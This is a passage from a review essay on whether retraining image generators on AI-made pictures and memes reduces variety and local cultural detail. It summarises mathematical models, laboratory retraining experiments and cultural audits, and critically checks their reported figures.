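Enough real data removes this sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues show that, with K candidates, there is a single stable outcome if the share of real data exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is 75% for four candidates. A smaller share can be enough, as in the local-motif example.

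Repeated training preserves more variety when groups choose separately. In the model in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), one group makes a fixed fraction of the choices and another group makes the rest. If each group strongly prefers its own kind of picture, each kind's share approaches the fraction of choices made by the group that prefers it, whatever the starting shares were, so both kinds survive without any real data.

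The preference of the smaller group has to be strong, however. Suppose fans of the local motif make 10% of the choices and favour it by a factor c, while everyone else favours the generic motif two to one. When the local motif is rare, each round multiplies its share by about

0.1 × c + 0.9 / 2

If the fans favour the motif fivefold, the factor is 0.95 and the motif slowly disappears. If they favour it tenfold, the factor is 1.45, so the motif recovers when rare and settles at 10%. The team's tests with small images also suggest that minorities are vulnerable, since groups with 10% to 30% of the choices preserved almost no variety.

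On a real platform, fans of a regional meme may have their own groups and hashtags, where their choices count separately. If everyone's likes go into one ranking, the result could be closer to the average-taste case.

Local material does worse if every picture has to please two groups in turn. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a developer who filters the data before the public selects from the results. If their tastes partly overlap, only the pictures that both rate highest survive. If their tastes don't overlap at all, the public chooses only from what the developer's taste allows. A joke that people in one region love would disappear if the developer's automatic beauty filter removed it. But the model assumes that the original human data shrink to a negligible share and that no new human work arrives, which is much harsher than current practice.

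Some users may also deliberately select misleading examples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from such users in tests on small images.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that models with different real data can also grow more alike by learning from one another. Suppose a motif makes up 10% of one developer's real data and 50% of another's, and each model trains half on its developer's data and half on the other model's output. Without any selection, the motif settles at about 23% of the first model's output and 37% of the second's. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 13, but the motif becomes more common in the first model's output than in its developer's real data.

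### Novelty, changing tastes and imitation

In all these curation models, people keep preferring the same thing or come to prefer what they see most. People who follow memes may get bored instead. Ferbach and colleagues leave rewards for diversity as an open question, but a simple calculation shows how much such rewards could change the outcome. Suppose rarity is so attractive that each round replaces a motif's odds with their square root. A local motif with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% share) would move to 1 to 3 (25%) after one round and to about 1 to 1.7 (37%) after two.

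Italian Brainrot gives some support to this idea, since fans kept adding characters. But people who want novelty may prefer a new hybrid animal to an old festival costume, even if pictures of the costume are very rare.

The basic formulas also cannot produce new motifs. They multiply existing shares, so a motif that starts at zero stays at zero unless fresh data bring it in. Selection models can describe how a new character such as Tung Tung Tung Sahur spreads or fades after it appears, but not how often people will invent one.

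Users' tastes may also shift towards what models produce. In a model by Wei, Xie and colleagues, users' preferences move each round towards the average output of the latest generative model. If that model trains only on selected output, a motif with a large enough early lead can take over completely, and which motif does so can depend on the starting conditions. With enough real data, the outcome is the same whatever the starting conditions.

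Their proof requires the AI-made share of the data to be below about one sixth even with very weak selection, and below 0.3% if users can favour one picture over another by a factor of about seven. These limits are cautious, and the team's image tests remained stable with 10% AI-made data under much stronger selection.

The most doubtful assumption for the local motif is that the fresh data stay the same. If the motif's share of new human work fell from 10% to 5%, it would settle at about 3.4% of the model's output instead of 6.7%. People might also copy what they see, so that the motif was as common in the human half of each round's data as in the previous model's output. It would then fall to 2.5% after five rounds and eventually to zero. An AI-content filter would not prevent this, because people would have made the new pictures.

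## Laboratory experiments: images retrained on images and passed between models

The mathematical models reduce a generator to a bell curve or a list of motifs. Several teams have instead trained image models on AI-made pictures and measured what changed. The teams knew exactly which pictures were in their training data, which nobody knows for a web crawl. But their models were small, and none was trained on memes.

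### Generators trained on their own pictures

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a chain of face generators. They trained the first on photographs and each later one from scratch on AI-made faces alone. They did the same with handwritten digits. They tracked precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real pictures that resemble something the generator makes. A fall in recall means the generator covers less of the variety in real pictures.

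Both measures fell within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern, possibly a by-product of the network's design, grew stronger on the faces with each generation. By the tenth generation, the digits were illegible. The team named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease.

People don't post random output, so the team also used a setting that makes a generator stick to its most typical, best-looking pictures. This preserved quality, and the digits stayed legible, but variety fell even faster, until the model was drawing nearly the same version of each digit every time. The setting imitates an automatic filter for attractive images fairly well, but it's a poor match for a person choosing a meme, who may well post the strangest of the four results.

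Keeping the original photographs in every training set slowed the decline. The researchers concluded that this delays the decline but cannot prevent it. However, they ran the face generators for only a few generations, too few to tell whether the decline would continue indefinitely or level off, as the theory of accumulating data predicts it would. When they added as many new real digits as AI-made ones each round, the error settled at a steady level. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) argues more generally that outside information prevents the decline, either as fresh real data or through a verifier that decides which AI-made samples to keep.

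Alemohammad and colleagues also found pictures from four older generators in LAION-5B, so a little AI-made material had entered a major training set by 2022.

### Photographs replaced by Stable Diffusion pictures

The AI-made pictures a developer collects by crawling the web come mostly from other companies' generators. Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, simulated this with ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,400 pictures for each category from prompts such as "A photo of African elephant", replaced some of the photographs with these pictures, and trained new models on the mixture.

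As a control, they swapped in other photographs, found by searching Google and Flickr for the category names. Any new source of pictures differs somewhat from ImageNet, and the control shows how much that difference alone lowers performance.

| Photographs replaced | Classifier accuracy with AI-made pictures | Classifier accuracy with other web photographs | Recall of a generator trained on the AI-made mixture |
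|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 64.4% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 62.1% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% | 58.5% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% | 49.0% |
| 100% | 15.7% | 61.3% | 36.4% |

The classifier, a model that names what a photograph shows, lost little accuracy until no real photographs were left in its training data. When 20% of the training images were generated, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, half of which would also have been lost with web photographs. Part of the drop at 100% came from ambiguous class names. In ImageNet, "titi" means a monkey, but the word also names people, plants and places, and the pictures Stable Diffusion made for it showed a mix of subjects.

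The last column is more relevant to how memes might affect later generators. It shows results from an image generator that the team trained from scratch, at only 64 by 64 pixels, and whose recall fell at every step. A shortage of photographs does not explain the fall, because a generator trained on only a fifth of ImageNet had a recall of 64.6%, and recall dropped to 49% when the team filled in the other four-fifths with AI-made pictures.

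As the share of AI-made pictures rose to 40%, the generator lost variety, but its FID, a common quality score, improved from 14.9 to 11.0. FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. A developer who tracked only FID would have thought the AI-made pictures were helping. This is the most direct laboratory evidence here for homogenization from another model's output, though it covers only one round of training and one source of AI-made pictures.

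Hataya and colleagues also trained the classifier on all of ImageNet plus AI-made pictures equal to 80% of its size, instead of replacing real pictures with AI-made ones. Accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.0%. They didn't repeat the test with the image generator, where it would have been most informative.

### Does retraining amplify bias?

Stable Diffusion tends to draw doctors as men and nurses as women, so a model trained on its pictures might be even more biased. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, using 2.77 million captioned web images. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the images with Stable Diffusion pictures made from the same captions. They trained OpenCLIP, which matches images with text, on the resulting datasets and measured its bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. They ran a similar test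 on models that write captions.

Some biases grew and others shrank, with no consistent pattern. OpenCLIP's ability to find the right image for a caption barely changed, even when every training image was AI-made. However, this ability was weak from the start because the dataset was less than a hundredth the size of the original CLIP's.

The team suggests two reasons for this result. The web images may already have had the same biases as the generator, so replacing them with generated images would change little. Stable Diffusion also drew blurry faces, from which a model can learn little about age or gender. If the blurry faces explain the result, it may not hold for newer generators, which draw faces well.

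The design also depends on people asking a generator for the same things they photograph and caption. That's a reasonable assumption for stock pictures, but it fails for memes such as a shark in trainers, which nobody was photographing and captioning.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, traced a shift in gender bias to colour saturation. They retrained an early Stable Diffusion model for ten rounds on its own pictures, using 1,000 captions, then asked it for pictures of people in ten occupations without mentioning gender. The share of women generally rose, even in occupations where the model already drew mostly women. The colours also became more saturated with each round. When the researchers reduced the saturation after every round, the gender balance moved back towards its starting point for most occupations.

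They infer that the model associates vivid colour with women. The fix supports this, though the evidence comes from one model and one training set. If the finding holds more widely, a purely visual trait, such as the yellowish cast of GPT-4o's pictures, could change who or what a later model draws, even if no one chose or liked those subjects.

Retraining the image generator on generated pictures reduced the variety of its output four times as fast as retraining it on real photographs. In a separate test, a captioning model retrained on its own captions became less grammatical but used a wider range of words each round, so collapse does not always reduce variety.

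Hu and colleagues also tried several ways to slow the damage to the image generator. They measured the damage by FID. Only the comparison between rows matters, because the score depends heavily on how many pictures a team compares.

| Training material in each of ten rounds | FID at the end (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The model's latest pictures, original captions | 253.2 |
| Pictures from the original model only | 242.1 |
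| Latest pictures, each caption beginning "Synthetic image of" | 244.5 |
| Latest pictures, new captions from a model that never changes | 223.1 |
| Latest pictures mixed with some from Flux.1, a newer generator | 194.2 |
| Latest pictures, new captions from a model that is also retrained | 312.5 |

The second row has no feedback loop, because the training pictures always come from the same untouched model, but its result is almost as bad as the first row's. By this measure, most of the damage came from training repeatedly on a small set of AI-made pictures, and the feedback added only a little.

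Marking the captions as synthetic helped slightly, but so did starting each caption with a "#" (245.2), so the model apparently did not use the label's meaning. Fresh captions helped more. Developers who have a model rewrite their captions are doing something similar. The last row shows the risk of also training the captioning model on AI-made pictures.

### Newer generators, worse training data

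All the generators in these retraining experiments are old by now. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that newer generators' pictures are worse training material, although they look more realistic. They took thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025 and had each make 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet categories. They trained a separate classifier on each generator's pictures alone, then tested it on real photographs.

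| Source of the training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

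The gap between the oldest and newest models is very large, although the decline isn't steady and Stable Diffusion 3.0 beat its predecessor. Models trained to locate objects or trace their outlines showed much the same trend. The right-hand column shows that the classifiers didn't simply fail to learn. One trained on Qwen-Image's pictures could sort that generator's koalas and go-karts almost perfectly but could barely sort real ones.

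The team proposes two main causes. The first is that newer models' images cover only a small part of the range found in real photographs. Given only a category name, these models tend to put one tidy object in the middle of the frame against a plain or blurred background. The Echo-4o team had noticed the same tendency in GPT-4o and liked it.

The second cause is texture. When the researchers reduced every picture to a map of distances, which removes colour and surface, the gap to real data narrowed. When they used a classifier that sees only patches nine pixels wide, the gap grew. Compression alone, without any image generation, removes some fine detail. The team passed real photographs through Flux's compression network and back, then trained on the results. Overall accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.6%, while the accuracy of a classifier that used only the finest detail fell from 51.6% to 37.7%.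 This fits Meituan's complaint that AI-made pictures gave its generator's output a greasy look.

Better prompts fixed part of the problem. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real photograph in two or three sentences, then used those descriptions as prompts. The resulting images were much more varied, but their texture hardly improved. Hataya and colleagues had also tried longer prompts, using a program to add phrases such as "taken with iPhone", but accuracy only rose from 15.7% to 18.6%. The descriptions probably helped more because they contained information about real scenes. A person who thinks of a crocodile crossed with a bomber also supplies something the generator would not have produced from a category name alone.

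These classifiers were trained only on AI-made pictures, which no developer would do with a web crawl. In Hu's experiment, mixing in pictures from Flux.1 helped more than any other remedy. Pictures from a newer generator can evidently be a poor substitute for photographs and still be better training data than a model's own output.

### An image model and a captioning model in a loop

The experiment that received the most press attention, reported in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), connected two trained models without retraining either. Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a sentence, and LLaVA, a model that interprets images, described the picture in no more than 50 words. Stable Diffusion XL then generated a new picture from that description, and the exchange continued for 100 rounds.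 After the first picture, neither model was given the original sentence.

To make the starting sentences as different as possible, the team had a language model write short scenes from random words, then spent 2,000 steps replacing whichever scene was most like the others. It ran each of the final 100 sentences at seven levels of randomness in LLaVA's wording, for a total of 700 runs.

One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents. The first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room with no political content. Most runs quickly moved away from their subject. After about 20 rounds, the amount of change from one description to the next became steady, and it was larger when randomness was higher.

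The runs also ended on similar subjects, a result the researchers call "visual elevator music". They used an algorithm to sort the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, a number suggested by a rule of thumb. The groups included stormy lighthouses, city streets at night, gothic cathedrals, palaces, rustic buildings, villages, food and sport.

The count of 12 groups depends heavily on the method. The algorithm will divide any set of texts into groups, and the same rule gave roughly 15 to 20 groups when applied to each level of randomness separately. The researchers take the lower pooled figure as a sign that all seven levels lead to the same motifs, which is plausible. Three of the 12 groups are types of grand interior, while another combines landscapes and animals. The pictures are clearly repetitive, but the paper overstates their similarity when it calls them "nearly identical".

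Hintze and colleagues tested whether the result was due to the two models used. They paired four image generators with four captioning models and ran each pair from 40 starting sentences. The runs again ended in clusters of similar pictures. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from step to step, and the choice of generator only 0.2%. Those figures are about the speed of change, so they don't show which model causes the drift towards lighthouses. The range of models was also narrow, since two of the generators were versions of Stable Diffusion and three of the captioning models were versions or relatives of LLaVA.

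Longer runs were examined only informally. Over 1,000 rounds, the picture reached by round 100 mostly kept coming back, with occasional jumps to a different motif.

The instructions may also have shaped the outcome. The team asked LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which encourages mentions of storms and dramatic light. Descriptions of fifty words also leave little room for detail. The researchers tried longer ones but found that their measure of distance could not compare texts of such different lengths, so it is unknown how much longer descriptions would slow the drift.

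Other loops suggest that some subjects survive better than others. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started from photographs. From the tenth round on, fewer than 40% of the pictures that began with a toilet or a fire hydrant still showed one, but the shares for people, elephants, trains and apples did not fall in the same way. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) used pictures of faces showing different emotions, and successive images were very similar from the second round on.

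Because neither model was retrained, the loop only brings out tendencies that the two models had already acquired. It would do so even if no AI-made picture had ever entered a training corpus. The closest everyday equivalent is asking a chatbot to describe a meme and then redraw it from the description.

Generators show such preferences even without a loop. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that Midjourney produces the same few pictures for unrelated or unfamiliar prompts, including one of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Newer models still have these preferences. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 drew "marriage" three times and repeated rings and hearts, and it drew "freedom" with open arms or released birds. Other models used different images for the same words.

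Hintze and colleagues compare their loop to experiments in which people retell a story in a chain, each from memory, until it fits what the tellers already expect. In a published reply, *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026) call this comparison "myopic". They argue that people can seek out unfamiliar material if they value it, whereas a model is limited to a training set in which Western and commercial pictures are heavily over-represented. The two views are partly compatible, since Hintze's team also blames the training data for the particular motifs. The dispute matters for memes because people in a chain can deliberately change its direction.

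### People back in the chain

The retraining experiments used a fixed list of captions or category names in place of people. No one invented new variants the way fans of Italian Brainrot did, so the experiments probably overstate the loss of variety.

The experiments also used high shares of AI-made images. The lowest nonzero share in the ImageNet and bias experiments was 20%, while a good filter might leave about 1%. If the damage shrank in proportion, a 1% share would lower the accuracy of Hataya's classifier by about 0.06 points, too little to notice. No one has tested whether the damage shrinks this way. With 1.2 million photographs, ImageNet is also a thousandth the size of LongCat-Image's corpus. A motif that appears in one picture in a million would have about one example in ImageNet and over a thousand in LongCat-Image's corpus.

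The best evidence from chains that include people comes from the website Artbreeder, which hosts "remix parties" where users start from one picture and build on one another's AI-made versions. For *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) collected 130,882 images from 368 parties held between April 2024 and May 2025. They measured novelty by how unusual an image was compared with images from other parties, and complexity by how many separate regions software found in it.

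The paper reports that images become simpler and drift towards shared themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. Its numbers support a weaker claim. Later images in a party were less novel and less complex, but by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation for a typical difference in time. Images more steps away from the starting picture were, if anything, slightly more complex. These estimates control for what each image inherited from its parents, so the total drift over a long chain could be larger. The evidence for shared themes comes from looking over a map of the images, with no count of how often each theme appeared.

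Writing an unusual text prompt raised an image's novelty about 25 times as much as a comparable difference in time lowered it. People also raised novelty a little by combining dissimilar pictures.

Users liked slightly different images from the ones they remixed. For a typical difference in novelty, the more novel image got about 4% more likes and 1% fewer remixes. More complex images also got about 7% fewer remixes. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that simple pictures are easier to alter, much as musicians sample plain drum breaks. They advise caution, because their model explains only 9% of the variation in remixes, and the party rules told users to keep part of the original. Still, mathematical models that treat selection as one preference would not capture a difference between liking and copying.

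People can also fail to correct drift because they don't notice it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that after AI models passed texts along for 100 rounds, readers may overlook the changes or even prefer the altered version.

Artbreeder has no comparison group without people, so it can't show how much variety they add. A controlled chain could measure this. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026), people and AI agents take turns editing the code of a drawing, with people taking 75%, 50% or 25% of the turns. In other versions, people only give the instructions or only choose between the results. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) uses a similar design for text, with a person planning, writing, reviewing or revising while AI does the rest. A team could run such chains with memes, train a small generator on the output of each, and test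 whether generators trained on chains with more human turns produce more varied pictures.

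## Studies of culture: uniformity and the loss of local detail

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) compared short essays that Indians wrote with and without help from a language model. The essays written with help had a more varied vocabulary but were harder to tell from American ones. Some also lacked the details that a person who knows a festival or a dish would normally supply.

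Whether works become more alike is therefore a separate question from whether they lose local detail. Most research on culture covers the early steps of the path, where people generate, choose and post things. None of the teams in this section retrained a generator on memes.

### Writing with suggestions

Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. In each country, about half the participants, 36 Indians and 29 Americans chosen at random, received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever they paused, the model offered up to ten words, which they could accept with the Tab key. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival.

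The team scored the similarity of pairs of texts on the same topic. An Indian and an American text scored 0.48 on average without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The table gives such changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much the scores normally vary.

| Texts compared | Rise in similarity (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Indian and American, both with suggestions | 0.44 |
| Indian texts with one another | 0.26 |
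| American texts with one another | 0.33 |
| Indian with suggestions, American without | 0.22 |
| American with suggestions, Indian without | 0.12 |

The last two rows are evidence that Indians moved towards American style more than Americans moved towards Indian style, though the difference is modest. Americans who used the model also moved slightly towards the way Indians write unaided, so some of the convergence must come from generic phrasing that suits either country.

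A simple classifier correctly guessed the writer's country for 90.6% of texts written without AI help and 83.5% of those written with it. For emails, which rarely mention anything obviously Indian or American, accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI help to 60% with it. Guessing "Indian" for every AI-assisted email would have been right 55% of the time.

The paper's tiny p-values overstate the certainty of these results, because the main significance test treated almost 7,000 pairs of texts as independent even though they came from only 118 people.

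The loss of detail is clearest in the examples. An unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows, while one written with suggestions described lights, sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth". An unaided essay on biryani mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while an assisted one praised "rich flavors and spices". These examples don't show how common the change was, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

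People's choice of subject changed less. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 assisted Indian essays on food and in none of the 24 unaided ones. The share of festival essays about Christmas rose from 12.5% to 13.9%. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, but chance could explain that drop because the groups were so small.

If researchers had measured only vocabulary, the suggestions would have seemed to make Indian writing more diverse. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) similarly reports that documents written entirely by AI had a far more varied vocabulary than human documents but shared a recognisable style, so variety within each text is a poor guide to variety between texts.

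A person captioning a meme might resist such suggestions more than a paid participant who has to write at least 50 words. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with jokes or images.

### Millions of similar prompts

On CivitAI, a website where people share AI-made pictures and modified versions of Stable Diffusion, many users write nearly identical prompts. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) studied 5.9 million English prompts from October 2023 to April 2024 in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*. They removed exact repeats, shortened the rest to 20 words or tags, and looked for prompts that shared at least 16 of them. About two-thirds of some 2.5 million prompts had such a near-duplicate.

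The monthly share of near-duplicates rose from roughly 70% to more than 83%. Every monthly figure is higher than the overall share of two-thirds, which is inconsistent, so the true level is uncertain. The number of words people effectively used, measured separately, fell from about 3,500 in early 2024 to under 2,000 in April.

Much of the repeated wording consists of quality terms such as "masterpiece", "best quality" and "8k". In February 2024, nearly 40% of prompts also contained a string of rating tags that nobody had used in earlier months. The researchers link this to Pony Diffusion, a model released in January that responds to such tags. Two people could begin with the same string and then ask for different characters, so the near-duplicate count probably overstates how similar users' ideas were.

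The variety of the pictures, measured by estimating how many distinct images a set contains, generally rose until February and then fell. Months with a broader prompt vocabulary tended to have more varied pictures, with a correlation of 0.52, but this doesn't prove that repetitive prompts caused repetitive pictures. Pony Diffusion was trained mainly on anime, cartoons and similar art, so its popularity could have narrowed both the prompts and the pictures.

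CivitAI's users also have particular tastes. The largest groups of near-duplicates describe attractive women, often blonde, and by April the word "hair" appeared in 93% of prompts. The study excluded the 3% of prompts in other languages, where local references might have been more common.

### Similar meanings on the open web

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which found AI text on about 35% of new web pages, also measured how similar new pages were to one another. The study sampled new English pages from 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025 and compared the longest paragraph on each page. In months with more AI text, the paragraphs tended to be closer in meaning, with a correlation of 0.47 (p = 0.004).

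The study found no clear flattening of individual writing style. The correlation was 0.24, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17), but with only 33 monthly values, the study could have missed a modest effect. Yet 83% of the American adults surveyed leaned towards agreeing that distinct styles were disappearing.

AI text became more common throughout the period, so it would correlate with anything else that changed steadily over those years. Comparing pages directly avoids this problem. AI-written or AI-assisted pages had an average similarity of 0.070 to one another, a third higher than the 0.053 for other pages. Both figures are close to zero because random web pages have little in common. Some of the similarity may come from the topic, if businesses use AI for the same few kinds of page.

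Average similarity across the whole web would rise by much less than a third. If 35% of pages contain AI text, only about 12% of random pairs consist of two such pages (0.35²). If mixed pairs are no more alike than pairs of human-written pages, the average would rise from 0.0526 to 0.0547, or about 4%.

AI text can even increase the variety of a collection. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that AI-written news articles differed from human-written ones on the same topic, which raised the overall range of meaning. But the AI articles varied less among themselves, so a reader who saw only those would get a narrower range.

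Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages scored twice as high for positive sentiment as other pages. Many memes are satire or complaint, which a shift towards cheerful writing would affect first.

### Chalets, pyramids and snow

Many commercial image generators rewrite a user's prompt before drawing the image, and users usually can't see the new version or turn this step off. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rewriting adds stereotypes. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room". They added a place and translated each prompt into a language spoken there, for 31 combinations of place and language. They sent all 8,960 prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image 1.5 and to Google's Imagen 4.

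The rewritten prompts for the United States stayed closest to those with no place specified, followed by those for the United Kingdom and then Germany. Language can't be the whole explanation, because the German prompts stayed closer to the English default than the English prompts for Australia and India did.

To measure how far the rewriting reduces a place to a few clichés, the team calculated a flattening score:

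flattening = (D + S) / 2

D is the share of the words added for a place that are distinctive of that place. S is the share of prompts that receive at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the added vocabulary is distinctive and 90% of prompts receive one of those ten words, the score is 0.55.

Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Their ten most distinctive words, which included "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared for between 77% and 96% of prompts. Snow and birch trees appeared for Finland even when the prompt was about politics or advertising. Pyramids and sphinxes appeared for Egypt, and sombreros and cacti for Mexico. By this measure, two of the richest parts of Europe fared worst, although the paper's summary emphasises non-Western places.

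Stereotypes like these complicate any measurement of uniformity because they make pictures of the same country more alike but increase the differences between pictures of different countries. If a researcher pooled all the pictures, the chalets and pyramids might raise the average distance between pictures. Yet a picture can be clearly Swiss and still contain nothing that a person from Lausanne would recognise as local.

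The team also tested whether the rewriting causes the stereotypes in the pictures. They took English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and gave both the originals and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open generators that have no rewriting step. The rewritten prompts raised the pictures' flattening scores from 0.75 to 0.86 in one generator and from 0.85 to 0.98 in the other. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only after rewriting. For India, the generators added bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts.

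Prompt rewriting is one cause among several. In the three commercial systems, between 33% and 46% of the distinctive features in the pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The rest came from other sources, such as the image model. The rewriter is a language model and presumably learned its clichés from its training data, but a developer could change its instructions without retraining anything.

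### Local detail in video

*CultureVidBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent audit of how video generators depict different countries. It contains 1,000 prompts about food, greetings, weddings and other customs in 12 countries. For a sample of 168 prompts, three people from the country concerned rated the clips from seven generators. The table gives some of their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

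| Generator | Cultural element | Action | Visible text | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

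Han and colleagues conclude that generators follow prompts well but often miss cultural detail. However, these ratings show only a small gap between the two. Veo scored slightly higher on the cultural element than on the action, and generators that did poorly on one usually did poorly on the other. Visible text is a much clearer weakness. Even the best generators scored only 0.43 on it, so shop signs and captions are among the local details they are most likely to get wrong.

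Buildings, clothing and food were easier for the generators than customs and rituals. One prompt asked for an Ethiopian making the sign of the cross, which requires pinching the fingers together, and all the generators had trouble with the gesture. One generator depicted shogi, a Japanese board game, as something like chess.

Scores from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were higher for the United States than for Ethiopia, Malaysia and Nigeria. Its scores agreed with the human raters' scores nearly as well as the raters' scores agreed with one another, but the model may have learned less about Ethiopian customs than about American ones.

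Neither audit followed the same generators over time, so a low score for an Ethiopian gesture may mean that the model never learned it, not that it has lost it. Urman and colleagues deliberately leave it to people who live in Finland to say which details a better picture of the country should contain. *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes an evaluation method based on the judgements of such communities.

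### The taste built into a beauty filter

A developer can remove local detail by filtering the data before training begins. One such filter is LAION-Aesthetics, an automatic beauty rating that Meituan used on LongCat-Image's data. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced where the rating's standards came from and tested which images it rates highly.

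The rating program learned from about 429,000 pictures that people had scored from 1 to 10. About 60% were photographs from an English-language competition website, scored between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-made pictures scored by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active gave 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers scored the rest, which were meant to teach the program about text in images. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the nonprofit LAION, built the program alone and based several choices on his own taste, as he explained in a video.

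So AI-made pictures helped define "beauty" for a filter that developers then applied to human work. Most of those pictures had only one rating, while the competition photographs had about 200 each.

Taylor and colleagues ran the program on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high-quality images, and 60 of those were Japanese woodblock prints. The table uses a lower cut-off of 6.

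| Museum department | Images | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8% |
| Asian art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4% |
| Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Egyptian art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% |
| Islamic art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

The researchers describe the program's ratings as an "imperial gaze" that favours Western art. Greek and Roman art, in the bottom row, doesn't fit that description well, because it is central to the Western tradition but has the lowest median. The program seems to give low ratings to pictures of objects, such as statues and pots, as the researchers partly acknowledge. A filter based on those ratings would still remove much local culture, because masks, textiles and ceramics are objects too.

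The cut-off matters as much as the taste. Meituan used a cut-off of 4.5, which more than half of the images in every row except the last would pass. At 6, almost nothing would pass except paintings, photographs and prints.

In a second collection, mostly modern Western art, the program gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted city scenes. Only one of 762 Picassos scored that high. Illustrations and pop art, which look more like drawn memes, also scored poorly. In LAION's own data, images whose captions mention women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, while those whose captions mention men or gay people were less likely.

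Few developers disclose whether they still use this program, so its influence on current generators is unclear. When developers do use it, it narrows the training data, regardless of whether people or models made the pictures.

### Carrying a meme into another culture

If models could adapt a joke for another audience, they might add local versions instead of removing them. Zhao, Zhang and Ignat (2026), in *Beyond Translation*, tested this kind of adaptation on 6,315 memes, about half Chinese and half American. One model analysed each meme and wrote a new caption for the other culture, and a generator drew a matching picture. Three people who knew both cultures rated a tenth of the results at about 4 out of 5 overall.

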